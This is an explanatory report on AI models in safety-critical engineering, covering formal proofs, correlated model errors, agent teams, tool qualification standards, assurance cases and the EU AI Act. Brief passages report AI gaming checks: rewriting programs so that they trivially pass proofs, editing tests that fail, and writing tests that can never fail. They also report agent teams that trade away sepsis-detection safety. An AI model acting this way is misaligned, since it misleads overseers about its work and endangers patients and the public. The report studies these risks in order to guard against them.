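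The team did this for 239 harnesses. Each proof shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error and no failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead. The team penalised patches and audited all of them to stop Claude from rewriting programs so that they trivially couldn't crash. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

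The proofs apply to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, an open processor design. They don't cover multithreaded programs, which make up much of industrial software, or faults in real hardware.

The comparison with seL4 shows how far the cost has fallen, but the two results are not equivalent. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. Claude mostly proved that programs don't crash, and a program can calculate the wrong bending moment without crashing. Some of the harnesses test more than that, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

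Other projects have proved deeper properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's system for verifying code to the Signal messaging protocol. The system generated 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines (0.4% of the total) of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, with nearly 1.6 million lines of Rocq. People don't have to trust most of those lines, provided the main theorem is stated correctly.

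### When the specification is wrong

Lim and colleagues give an example of a valid proof about a faulty library. The library reads data from a stream in pieces. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof shows that this never crashes. The proof covers only programs that read once, so it misses a bug that affects later reads: the library doesn't subtract what it has already read when it calculates how much data is left. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will therefore read 16 bytes past the end.

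Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published some for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because they must cover sequences of any length, so the researchers offer them as open challenges. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. Their employer sells verification services, but their argument is hard to dispute.

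The specification therefore needs at least as much human attention as the code used to get. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), a team let AI agents write most of the proof scripts for a processor design. But the agents needed the team's approval to change the agreed design or specifications, and people reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand. The proof work also exposed a bug in a specification. Proof work commonly exposes such bugs, because a false statement can't be proved and the failed attempts often show why.

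Vendors have begun to offer AI code generation together with formal proof. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, from November 2026, promotes a product called GNAT Foundry that combines generated code with formal proof in SPARK and links to requirements. SPARK is a restricted form of the programming language Ada in which engineers write the specification into the code as contracts, such as "the span must be positive". AdaCore sells the tools, so its description is not evidence of how well they work. Its headline promise that the product "proves every line" also depends on what the contracts require, and no contract on a beam function can establish that the load should have been 15 kN/m.

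### Which outputs have no cheap check?

An engineer can check within minutes whether a listed hazard, such as "loss of coolant flow", applies to the plant, but may have to repeat much of the analysis to find a hazard missing from the list.

Modelling assumptions are similar. If an AI treats the 6 m beam as rigidly fixed at both ends, the maximum moment is wL²/12, or 30 kNm, and any solver that uses the same assumption will confirm that figure. If the real supports let the ends rotate freely, the moment is 45 kNm and the beam may be too weak. An engineer can easily check the assumption against the connection detail on the drawing if the AI states it, but will find it much harder to spot if the AI doesn't.

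A program can partly check the choice of load cases. Design codes list standard combinations of loads such as wind, snow and the weight of the structure, so the program can confirm that each combination is included. But this check won't detect a missing load that is specific to the project, such as a crane that the roof must carry during maintenance.

For hazard lists, a second independent analysis gives a rough idea of what is missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If one analyst finds n₁ hazards, another finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

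N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose the lists contain 20 and 18 hazards and share 12. The estimated total is 30, but the combined list contains only 26, so there are probably about four hazards that neither analyst found. If copies of one AI model produce both lists and share 17 hazards, the estimated total falls to about 21. The combined list also contains 21, so the analysis looks complete, but the lists may overlap so much only because the copies tend to miss the same hazards.

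### Can one AI check another?

A second AI is a cheap reviewer, but it can miss errors caused by misconceptions it shares with the first, so multiplying the two error rates can underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer catches 90% of them, two remain. But if a shared misconception causes ten of the errors, the reviewer misses all ten and catches nine of the others, so 11 remain.

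Engineers faced the same problem with *N-version programming*, which takes a majority vote among separately written versions of one program. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities wrote versions of a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a missile, and the versions often failed together.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Assuming that failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate the probability that no program would fail on a given input, P₀, and that exactly one would, P₁. The probability that at least two would fail was then 1 − P₀ − P₁, or 127 cases in a million. They found 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed together.

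About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. The students had made the same mistake about a difficult piece of mathematics, and the specification did not cause it.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately.

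Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages to create 69 versions from the original specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results.

| Who wrote the programs | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures found |
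|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI programs shared fewer failures than the students' programs did, but far more than they would have if they had failed independently. The nearly identical totals in three languages suggest that many of the models failed on the same few difficult inputs. Even so, groups of AI versions that voted on the output were on average more reliable than single programs.

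Models share errors outside programming too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Because of these shared errors, models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves.

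These models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

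People's errors seem to be more varied than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is very different from stress analysis, and nobody seems to have published such figures for engineering calculations. A firm can't easily get them from its own tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

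AI review is still useful because an AI's objection is often easy to check, even though its approval isn't. If the reviewer reports that the beam's load doesn't match the current drawing, an engineer can open the drawing and look, but the engineer learns much less from a report that everything is correct. A firm should therefore use AI reviewers to find errors, not to replace another check. The same caution applies to the reviewing agent planned for reactor licensing documents. Giving the reviewer the original sources and a solver, instead of the first AI's summary, also gives it a chance to notice a wrong input.

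### Agents check less when they work in teams

Adding agents can even reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine on the same tasks. The team had one manager and eight coders, who each wrote part of the program. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was only one to five points. In a second task,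 a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so an operator can't predict a team's behaviour from the strength of its model.

The transcripts suggest that the gap arose because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. They often treated such results as outside their assigned part. Across the five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points, and differences in testing the program, finding harmful results and fixing them accounted for 84% of it. These differences explained much less of the gap on the news task.

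Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

The study has some limits as evidence about engineering. It measured how agents trade safety against cost, not how often they miss a wrong number, and it covered only Claude models. Another Claude model read the transcripts, so some of the evidence on how AI agents check their work comes from an AI reviewer.

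But the same thing could happen with the beam. One agent extracts the loads, a second writes the script and a third drafts the report. Each does its part correctly, but none compares the 10 kN/m with the current drawing. Making one agent responsible for the whole calculation should make that comparison more likely. But if that agent runs on the same model as the others, it may well misread the drawing in the same way, so a person should check the load too, although people can also miss things.

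## Can an AI tool be qualified under existing safety standards?

A firm needs to qualify an AI system as a tool only if it wants to skip some of the checks on what the system produces. Existing standards leave some room to qualify a language model for a narrow checking task. But a general-purpose model almost certainly can't meet the requirements for writing safety-critical code that nobody verifies.

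The rule for qualifying tools is much the same in every industry. The European aviation safety agency applies it to AI in a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

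Under DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software in 2007, the purpose of qualification was to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates (quoted in Kornecki, 2007, *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*). A firm that wants to replace a code review with a language model therefore has to show that the model gives at least as much confidence as the review did.

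### How aviation qualifies a tool

DO-178C covers software that runs on aircraft. Its companion, DO-330, explains how to qualify the tools that help make that software. DO-178C doesn't apply to a stress calculation like the bracket's, but other fields can adopt DO-330 if they define their own criteria for using it.

A firm first decides whether a tool needs qualification. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, explains that a tool doesn't need qualification if the firm verifies its output independently of the tool. Projects typically use an unqualified compiler, for example, because testing the finished program also tests the compiler's output.

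If the tool does need qualification, the firm decides which of three criteria applies:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool could miss an error, and the firm uses its result to justify reducing or dropping some step other than the one the tool automates.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the firm drops only the step that the tool automates.

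The firm then combines the criterion with the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects. The result is a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the full table:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
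| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) points out that criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking. A tool under criterion 2 removes an extra layer. A firm that can't produce the evidence for TQL-4 can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but then has to keep the extra layer.

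Finally, the firm collects the evidence. At TQL-5, most of this work falls to the tool's user. The user writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what the tool must do on this project and in what environment, then installs the tool there and tests it against them. The user must also validate the requirements by checking that they are complete enough to justify skipping the manual step. TQL-5 has 14 objectives in all, and the developer doesn't have to supply records of how it built the tool.

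Qualification at the stricter levels depends much more on the tool's developer. At TQL-4, the documentation must describe every function of the tool and some details of its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool complies. TQL-1 has 76 objectives, and Rapita Systems compares its rigour to that for level A flight software.

A firm has to requalify a tool for each project. *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, a guide from the tool vendor LDRA, describes the kits of test cases and expected results that suppliers sell to reduce this work. The firm still has to show that the tool suits its project.

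Qualifying a tool that writes code is often not worth the effort. Kornecki saw no incentive to do so when checking the tool's output took much less work and led to the same result. Many such tools had contributed to certified aircraft without being qualified. For now, the same reasoning applies to language models.

### Cars, industrial systems and reactors

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, considers how much harm a tool could do and how likely the firm is to catch its errors. *Tool impact* is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the firm has high confidence that it will prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

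| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the firm can cite successful past use, evaluate how the developer built the tool, test the tool itself, or show that the developer followed a safety standard. Past use counts only for the version the firm used, so a good record with one language model doesn't transfer to its replacement. LDRA notes that aviation accepts only testing of the tool, while in other industries a certificate from a body such as TÜV can greatly simplify the process.

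IEC 61508, the general standard that many industries base their own on, classifies a tool by what it can affect. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a test program, could miss a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, generates output that contributes to the code directly or indirectly. For T2 and T3 tools, the firm must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, failing that, effective measures to control the faults the tool could cause.

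These classes don't fit language models neatly. The standard's examples of T1 include tools for managing requirements, as long as they don't generate code. But if a language model drafts the requirements and leaves one out, engineers may write code that lacks a safety function. A firm should probably treat that use as T3 rather than T1.

US nuclear regulations have no comparable set of levels. To comply with the design-check rules in Appendix B, most firms follow a more detailed quality standard, NQA-1. Under NQA-1, a firm that uses a computer program for design analysis can either verify the program in advance or verify its results each time. Advance verification means showing that the program gives correct solutions within defined limits for each parameter and that its mathematical model suits the physical problem.

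For a beam program, those limits might be spans from 1 to 12 m and loads up to 50 kN/m. A language model takes text as input, and nobody can define such limits for everything an engineer might type. In practice, a nuclear firm therefore has to verify the model's results each time. To rely on a commercial program without verifying each result, the firm would normally have to complete *commercial-grade dedication*, which means identifying the characteristics of the program that matter to safety and confirming each one, for example through tests or an inspection of the supplier.

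### One language model in three jobs

Suppose a firm uses one language model for several jobs on level A flight software. The table gives the likely classification of each job in aviation, and of the equivalent job under the car and industrial standards.

| Job | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that the firm fully verifies | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification | T3 |
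| Writes code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 |
| Writes tests that nobody reviews | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |
| Replaces a code review | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |
| Replaces a code review and lets the firm drop some tests | TQL-4 | TCL3 | T2 |

A model that writes code needs no qualification if the firm carries out every review, analysis and test in DO-178C, however often the model makes mistakes. If the firm skips that verification, the model has to meet 76 objectives. Its tool class under the industrial standard is T3 in both cases because the class depends on what the output affects, but full verification can serve as the measure that controls the model's errors.

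Writing tests looks safer because a bad test can't put an error into the aircraft, but it can hide one. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. A language model writes a test that calls the function twice with the same reading and checks that the answers match. The test never fails, even if every temperature is wrong. A reviewer should spot the problem, and if people review all the tests properly, the model doesn't need qualification for this job either.

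A firm that uses the same model to write both code and tests can lose the exemption from tool qualification without noticing. The exemption applies only if the firm verifies the code independently of the tool. If nobody reviews the model's tests and the firm counts a pass as verification, the check is arguably no longer independent. The model would then fall under criterion 1, which means TQL-1 for level A software.

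When the model replaces a review, its qualification level depends on what other work the firm drops or reduces. If the model checks that code follows the company's coding standard, and the firm drops only the manual version of that check, the model falls under criterion 3. If the firm also cites the model's approval as a reason to run fewer tests, the model falls under criterion 2.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, SAE World Congress, April 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by three factors: the model's autonomy, the impact of the use, and how observable the resulting artefacts are. Impact and observability resemble ISO 26262's ratings for tool impact and error detection. Autonomy has no direct equivalent in the older schemes, probably because a conventional tool does only what its user tells it to do. An agent that edits code, runs the tests and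 then edits the tests when they fail is riskier than a model that suggests one line at a time, even if both work on the same file.

Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They warn against both rejecting the models without good reason and relying on them too much.

### Where a general-purpose model doesn't fit

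Tool qualification assumes that someone can state what the tool should do. *ESBMC*, a May 2026 survey of a program that uses mathematical methods to search code for errors, lists what the program would need to qualify under DO-330, including a document that specifies its intended behaviour and the limits of what it covers. Engineers can test a tool against a requirement such as "Find every division by zero in this code", but not against one as vague as "Help engineers with their work".

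At TQL-5, this problem is manageable because the operational requirements have to cover only the functions the firm uses, so it could write precise requirements for one task and ignore the model's other abilities. At TQL-4 and above, the documentation has to describe everything the tool does, which isn't feasible for a general-purpose model. The National Academies report makes a similar point about machine learning inside products. The data determines what a trained component does, and the specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input.

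The stricter levels of DO-330 also assume that developers can identify how a tool fails and define how it should respond to prevent wrong outputs. A conventional converter can reject a load file that has no units and print an error message, but a language model may fill in assumed units and return a complete, plausible file. DO-330 lets developers define a tool's general response to abnormal conditions without listing every failure, but this requires extra tests and helps little when the input is normal and the output is wrong.

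Qualification also requires a stable version, which many AI systems lack. It applies to a particular version in a particular environment, and *ESBMC* notes that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification. The firm would also need one whenever a provider retired a hosted model. DO-178B also required qualified tools to be deterministic. Kornecki notes that the standard's definition of determinism concerns only the tool's output, so it may not require proof of how the tool works inside. A language model in a reliable deterministic mode might therefore satisfy it, but most hosted models wouldn't.

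Access to development records was a problem before language models. Kornecki explains that vendors of code generators treated their translation methods as trade secrets and rarely disclosed them. Unless a firm had built the tool itself or could obtain the details of its design, qualification was "most likely doomed". AI developers are similarly secretive, but disclosure would help less, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters of a language model the way an inspector can trace a line of a conventional code generator to the requirement it implements.

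In his slides, which cover European space standards as well as DO-178C, Seres writes that qualification is "currently not feasible for LLMs". He recommends treating language models as unqualified tools, tracing everything they generate, and recording whether someone has reviewed it. He doesn't argue the claim about feasibility in detail. His company, Astra Labs, sells a system for AI-assisted process assurance that produces documents for people to review, so it has an interest in this approach.

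His conclusion is well supported for TQL-1 to TQL-4, where the developer must provide a full account of the tool, but it is probably too sweeping for TQL-5, where the tool is treated as a black box. Nine months later, in the workshop talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) of the software company Wind River still presented as an open question whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement.

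### The case for a narrow, frozen model

The best candidate for qualification is a model that does one checking task and never changes. Suppose a firm wants to confirm that every software requirement contains something engineers can test. The check should accept "the pump shall start within 2 seconds" and reject "the pump shall start quickly". This would be hard to do with a conventional program because vague wording takes many forms.

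The firm downloads a model's weights, runs it on its own computers in a deterministic mode, and fixes the prompt, settings and software versions. It records a hash of each file. The only operational requirement is to flag every requirement that has no measurable limit. The task falls under criterion 3, so the firm doesn't need the developer's records.

The firm can also create test cases with known answers by deleting the limit from each of 3,000 requirements, then count how many the model flags. If the model flags all of them, the firm has shown with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.9% of such omissions. Engineers have a second chance to catch any the model misses when they write the tests, because a pass-or-fail test is hard to write for a requirement without a limit.

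The purpose of qualification supports this argument, because the model only has to be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools because they may be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. If the firm gave the same 3,000 cases to its reviewers and they caught 90%, the argument for qualifying the model would be strong.

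The main weakness of testing with artificial omissions is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. For example, "The pump shall start within normal limits" looks measurable, but it isn't unless another document defines those limits. Even a deterministic model can change its answer when someone rewords a requirement without changing its meaning. Engineers can examine the rule a conventional checker applies and choose tests around its boundaries. A language model has no such rule to examine, so the evidence is mostly statistical, and DO-330 doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

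The certification authority would therefore have to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. There seems to be no public record of an authority accepting a language model this way. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes DO-178C and DO-330 as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, so firms could also propose a different method.

For most tasks, qualifying a tool that checks the language model's output is easier than qualifying the model itself. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. A firm could let a language model write code and use a qualified static analyser to check it against the coding standard. The analyser is deterministic and has a stated purpose, so it suits the existing qualification process much better than the model does. It covers only the properties it was qualified to check, and the firm still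 has to verify everything else.

Adding a second language model is not a shortcut around qualification. In a note on dissimilar tools, Pothon explains that using two different tools for a task usually does not replace qualification. It changes the process, so the firm has to reassess whether each tool needs qualification and at what level.

### Which new standards cover AI tools?

Most new AI safety standards cover AI built into products, so they are little help to an engineer who wants to use a language model to write code or check a calculation.

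ED-324, known in the US as ARP6983, covers aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies developing it, were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting guidance is due in mid-2027.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is also about products, specifically road vehicles. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, considers it a significant step forward and suggests that other industries could use it as an interim measure. It covers confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models, which is a different problem from using an AI model as the tool.

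EASA's proposals mainly concern AI that assists or replaces people in aviation operations, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and sets out general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation.

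In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third AI concept paper, which adds guidance on advanced automation, and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Neither document is yet a settled route to qualifying an engineering tool. The agency's clearest statement on tool qualification is the general rule in its September paper, which contributes to international discussion and is not a regulation. But it refers to AI tools in any approved aviation organisation, so the same approach could eventually extend to work outside DO-178C, such as stress calculations.

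One older document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), covers AI as an engineering tool. It considers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that engineers use to design or develop a safety function. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* notes that an earlier draft ranked AI used in development as less critical than AI inside the safety function. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objected that this ranking ignored the actual risk of the whole system. An AI that misses a hazard when designing a reactor could do more harm than one inside a minor safety device.

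The most relevant of the new documents is ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, which will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements part covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, reported in June that the draft had an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The comment period for the examples closed on 11 April 2026, and there is no sign that any part has been published.

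Car makers may also get new rules. Hugues Bonnin of the automotive supplier AUMOVIO was due to speak at the Safety Critical Systems Club's event *AI in a Safety Workflow* about how the third edition of ISO 26262, TS 22440 and a future ISO 8800 will treat the evaluation and qualification of AI tools.

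## What documents would an auditor need?

An auditor needs documents about the AI system, which mostly come from developers and standards bodies, and documents about the particular output, which the engineering firm has to produce. The firm's documents matter more when the auditor is judging whether one calculation was acceptable.

| Item | Question it answers | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
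| Intended use and limits | What did the firm allow this AI to do? | Engineering firm |
| System description | Which model, prompts, tools and sources made up the system? | Engineering firm, with the supplier's details attached |
| Evaluation results | How well did this version do on similar work? | Engineering firm, plus the supplier's general tests |
| Change history | Did the engineer use the version that the firm tested? | Whoever controls the firm's software versions |
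| The output's own record | Where did each number and statement come from? | Project file |
| Checks performed | Which errors would someone have caught? | Project file |
| Known problems | What had already gone wrong, and could it affect this output? | Engineering firm, with updates from the supplier |
| Approvals | Who accepted the output, and for what purpose? | Document control |

The statement of intended use has to be specific enough for an auditor to identify work that falls outside it. "Assists with stress analysis" is too broad because it covers almost anything. If the statement is "Drafts stress reports for metal brackets under steady loads below 450 °C", an auditor can see that a report on a vibrating pipe was outside the limits.

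Many outputs come from the same version of a system, so the firm can describe and evaluate that version once and link each output to that record. The link has to lead to a saved copy that doesn't change. If it leads to current evaluation results, an auditor in ten years will see tests of a different model. The National Academies note that most safety-critical sectors already require version control and require new tests when a system changes.

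The list of known problems must help auditors assess reports written before a problem was discovered. Suppose a firm discovers in March that its AI sometimes uses room-temperature material strengths for hot parts. An auditor looking at a report from January needs to know which versions had the fault and whether anyone rechecked the reports already approved.

These documents can easily end up with no company responsible for them. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider that trains a model, the integrator that adds search, prompts and tools, and the deployer that uses the system. They find that deployments routinely have no named party responsible for the result. The engineering firm has to defend the design, so it should keep its own copy of everything its suppliers will release.

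### An assurance case for one stress report

An assurance case organizes all these documents into an argument for an overall claim. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a piece of evidence, and it explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose an AI drafts the stress report for the thicker, 25 mm version of the titanium bracket. The report gives a peak stress of 288 MPa and a strength of 620 MPa at 400 °C, so the safety factor is 2.15, above the required 1.5. The main claim is that the report is acceptable for design review, where senior engineers decide whether the design can go ahead. This is a weaker claim than saying the bracket is safe, and it is true only if all five claims below are true.

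| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are right | A checker compared the load, temperature, dimensions and strength with the current sources | A copying error would show up as a mismatch |
| The stress is right | An engineer calculated 288 MPa by hand without seeing the AI's script | The engineer is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the script |
| The report matches the calculation | A conventional program compared every number in the text with the solver's output | The program doesn't rely on a language model |
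| The load cases are complete | The AI filled in the design manual's checklist and an engineer read it | The manual lists the loads that earlier brackets had to carry |
| Someone else can reconstruct the result | A colleague reran the archived script using only the file | The colleague had no help from the originator |

The weakest of the five claims is that the load cases are complete. If the pipe vibrates and vibration isn't on the checklist, the bracket may crack even though the other four claims are true. Reading a list the AI has filled in is also a weaker check than writing one from scratch. The firm could ask a loads specialist to list the cases before seeing the AI's version, or it could measure vibration on a similar engine. If neither is possible in time, the report can state that nobody has assessed vibration. The reviewers could then discuss the design but withhold approval for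 manufacture.

This case doesn't rely on the AI's accuracy, because a person or a conventional program checks each part of the report directly. If the firm dropped the hand calculation, it would need evaluation results for the AI in its place.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a "living" case that software keeps up to date. Each claim becomes a small data record with a measured value, the method of measurement, the conditions and a hash of the exact file tested. Software can then block a release when required evidence is missing or a score is too low. For the bracket, software could flag the claim about inputs as soon as the load file changed, while a case kept on paper might stay out of date for months before anyone noticed. Zhao tested a prototype on a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, not on engineering work.

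Software that combines claims needs a sound rule for doing so. For two models that vote, Zhao suggests that a cautious rule might take the lower of their two scores. That rule would be too optimistic for the stress report, where every claim has to be true. If each of the five has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them are is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely for a real report, but a case that depends on many fairly likely claims can be much weaker than any one of them.

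### What existing documents supply

A *model card* is a developer's short account of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it does badly. A *system card* is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Both describe a release as a whole, so an auditor could learn from one that the developer had warned against unsupervised engineering use, but not which strength value the model used for the bracket.

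ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that an outside body found policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and a process for correcting problems. Certification makes it more likely that someone is maintaining the audit file, but a certified firm can still approve a wrong calculation.

Two other documents deal with the AI system itself. *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) is a recommended practice from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment. DNV argues that its conventional certificates, which normally last three to five years, don't suit AI because each new piece of data could invalidate them. It therefore recommends continuing assurance throughout a system's life and regularly updating the evidence. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in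 service. A system built on a pinned language model changes only when someone changes the model, prompt, tools or sources, so a firm can tie the evidence to each version.

In slides for DNV, Hafver (2025) recommends a modular approach where several organisations share responsibility. For an AI drafting tool, the supplier could provide evidence about the model, and the engineering firm could provide evidence about its own prompts and checks.

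TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue with university researchers since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes its core test, in which the developer must statistically define the domain where the system will be used, set minimum performance levels according to risk, and test the system on independent samples from that domain. Audits have often found a poorly defined domain or *data leakage*, where information from the test cases gets into training and inflates the score.

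Like tool qualification, this test suits a narrow task much better than a general-purpose assistant. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), an earlier version of the catalogue focused on low-risk models trained on labelled examples.

An auditor could use any of these documents as evidence about the AI system. None of them replaces the record of the bracket calculation.

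### Does the EU AI Act require such a file?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires much of the documentation an auditor would need about the system itself, but only for AI that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's intended purpose, version, design, training data, performance limits, risk management and changes, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.

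Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but they generally have to keep logs for only six months. Engineers may have to defend an aircraft part decades later, so a firm can't rely on a supplier's logs even when the Act applies.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Chaturvedi and colleagues give 2 August 2026, the previous date for Annex III uses. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified documentation form.

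An AI that only drafts engineering work almost certainly falls outside these duties. To count as high-risk under Annex I, it would have to be a regulated product itself or a *safety component* of one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as a system that is, or is intended to be, part of the product, and an AI that drafts a stress report for a bracket does not become part of the bracket.

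To count as a safety component under the Act, an AI system has to be a component, and the European Commission's examples are of AI working in equipment, such as a system that shuts down a pressure vessel. A language model that supplies the wrong strength for a hot bracket could still meet the other criteria. The European Union amended the Act to state that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission treats incorrect outputs as a kind of failure and accepts that a remote service can qualify.

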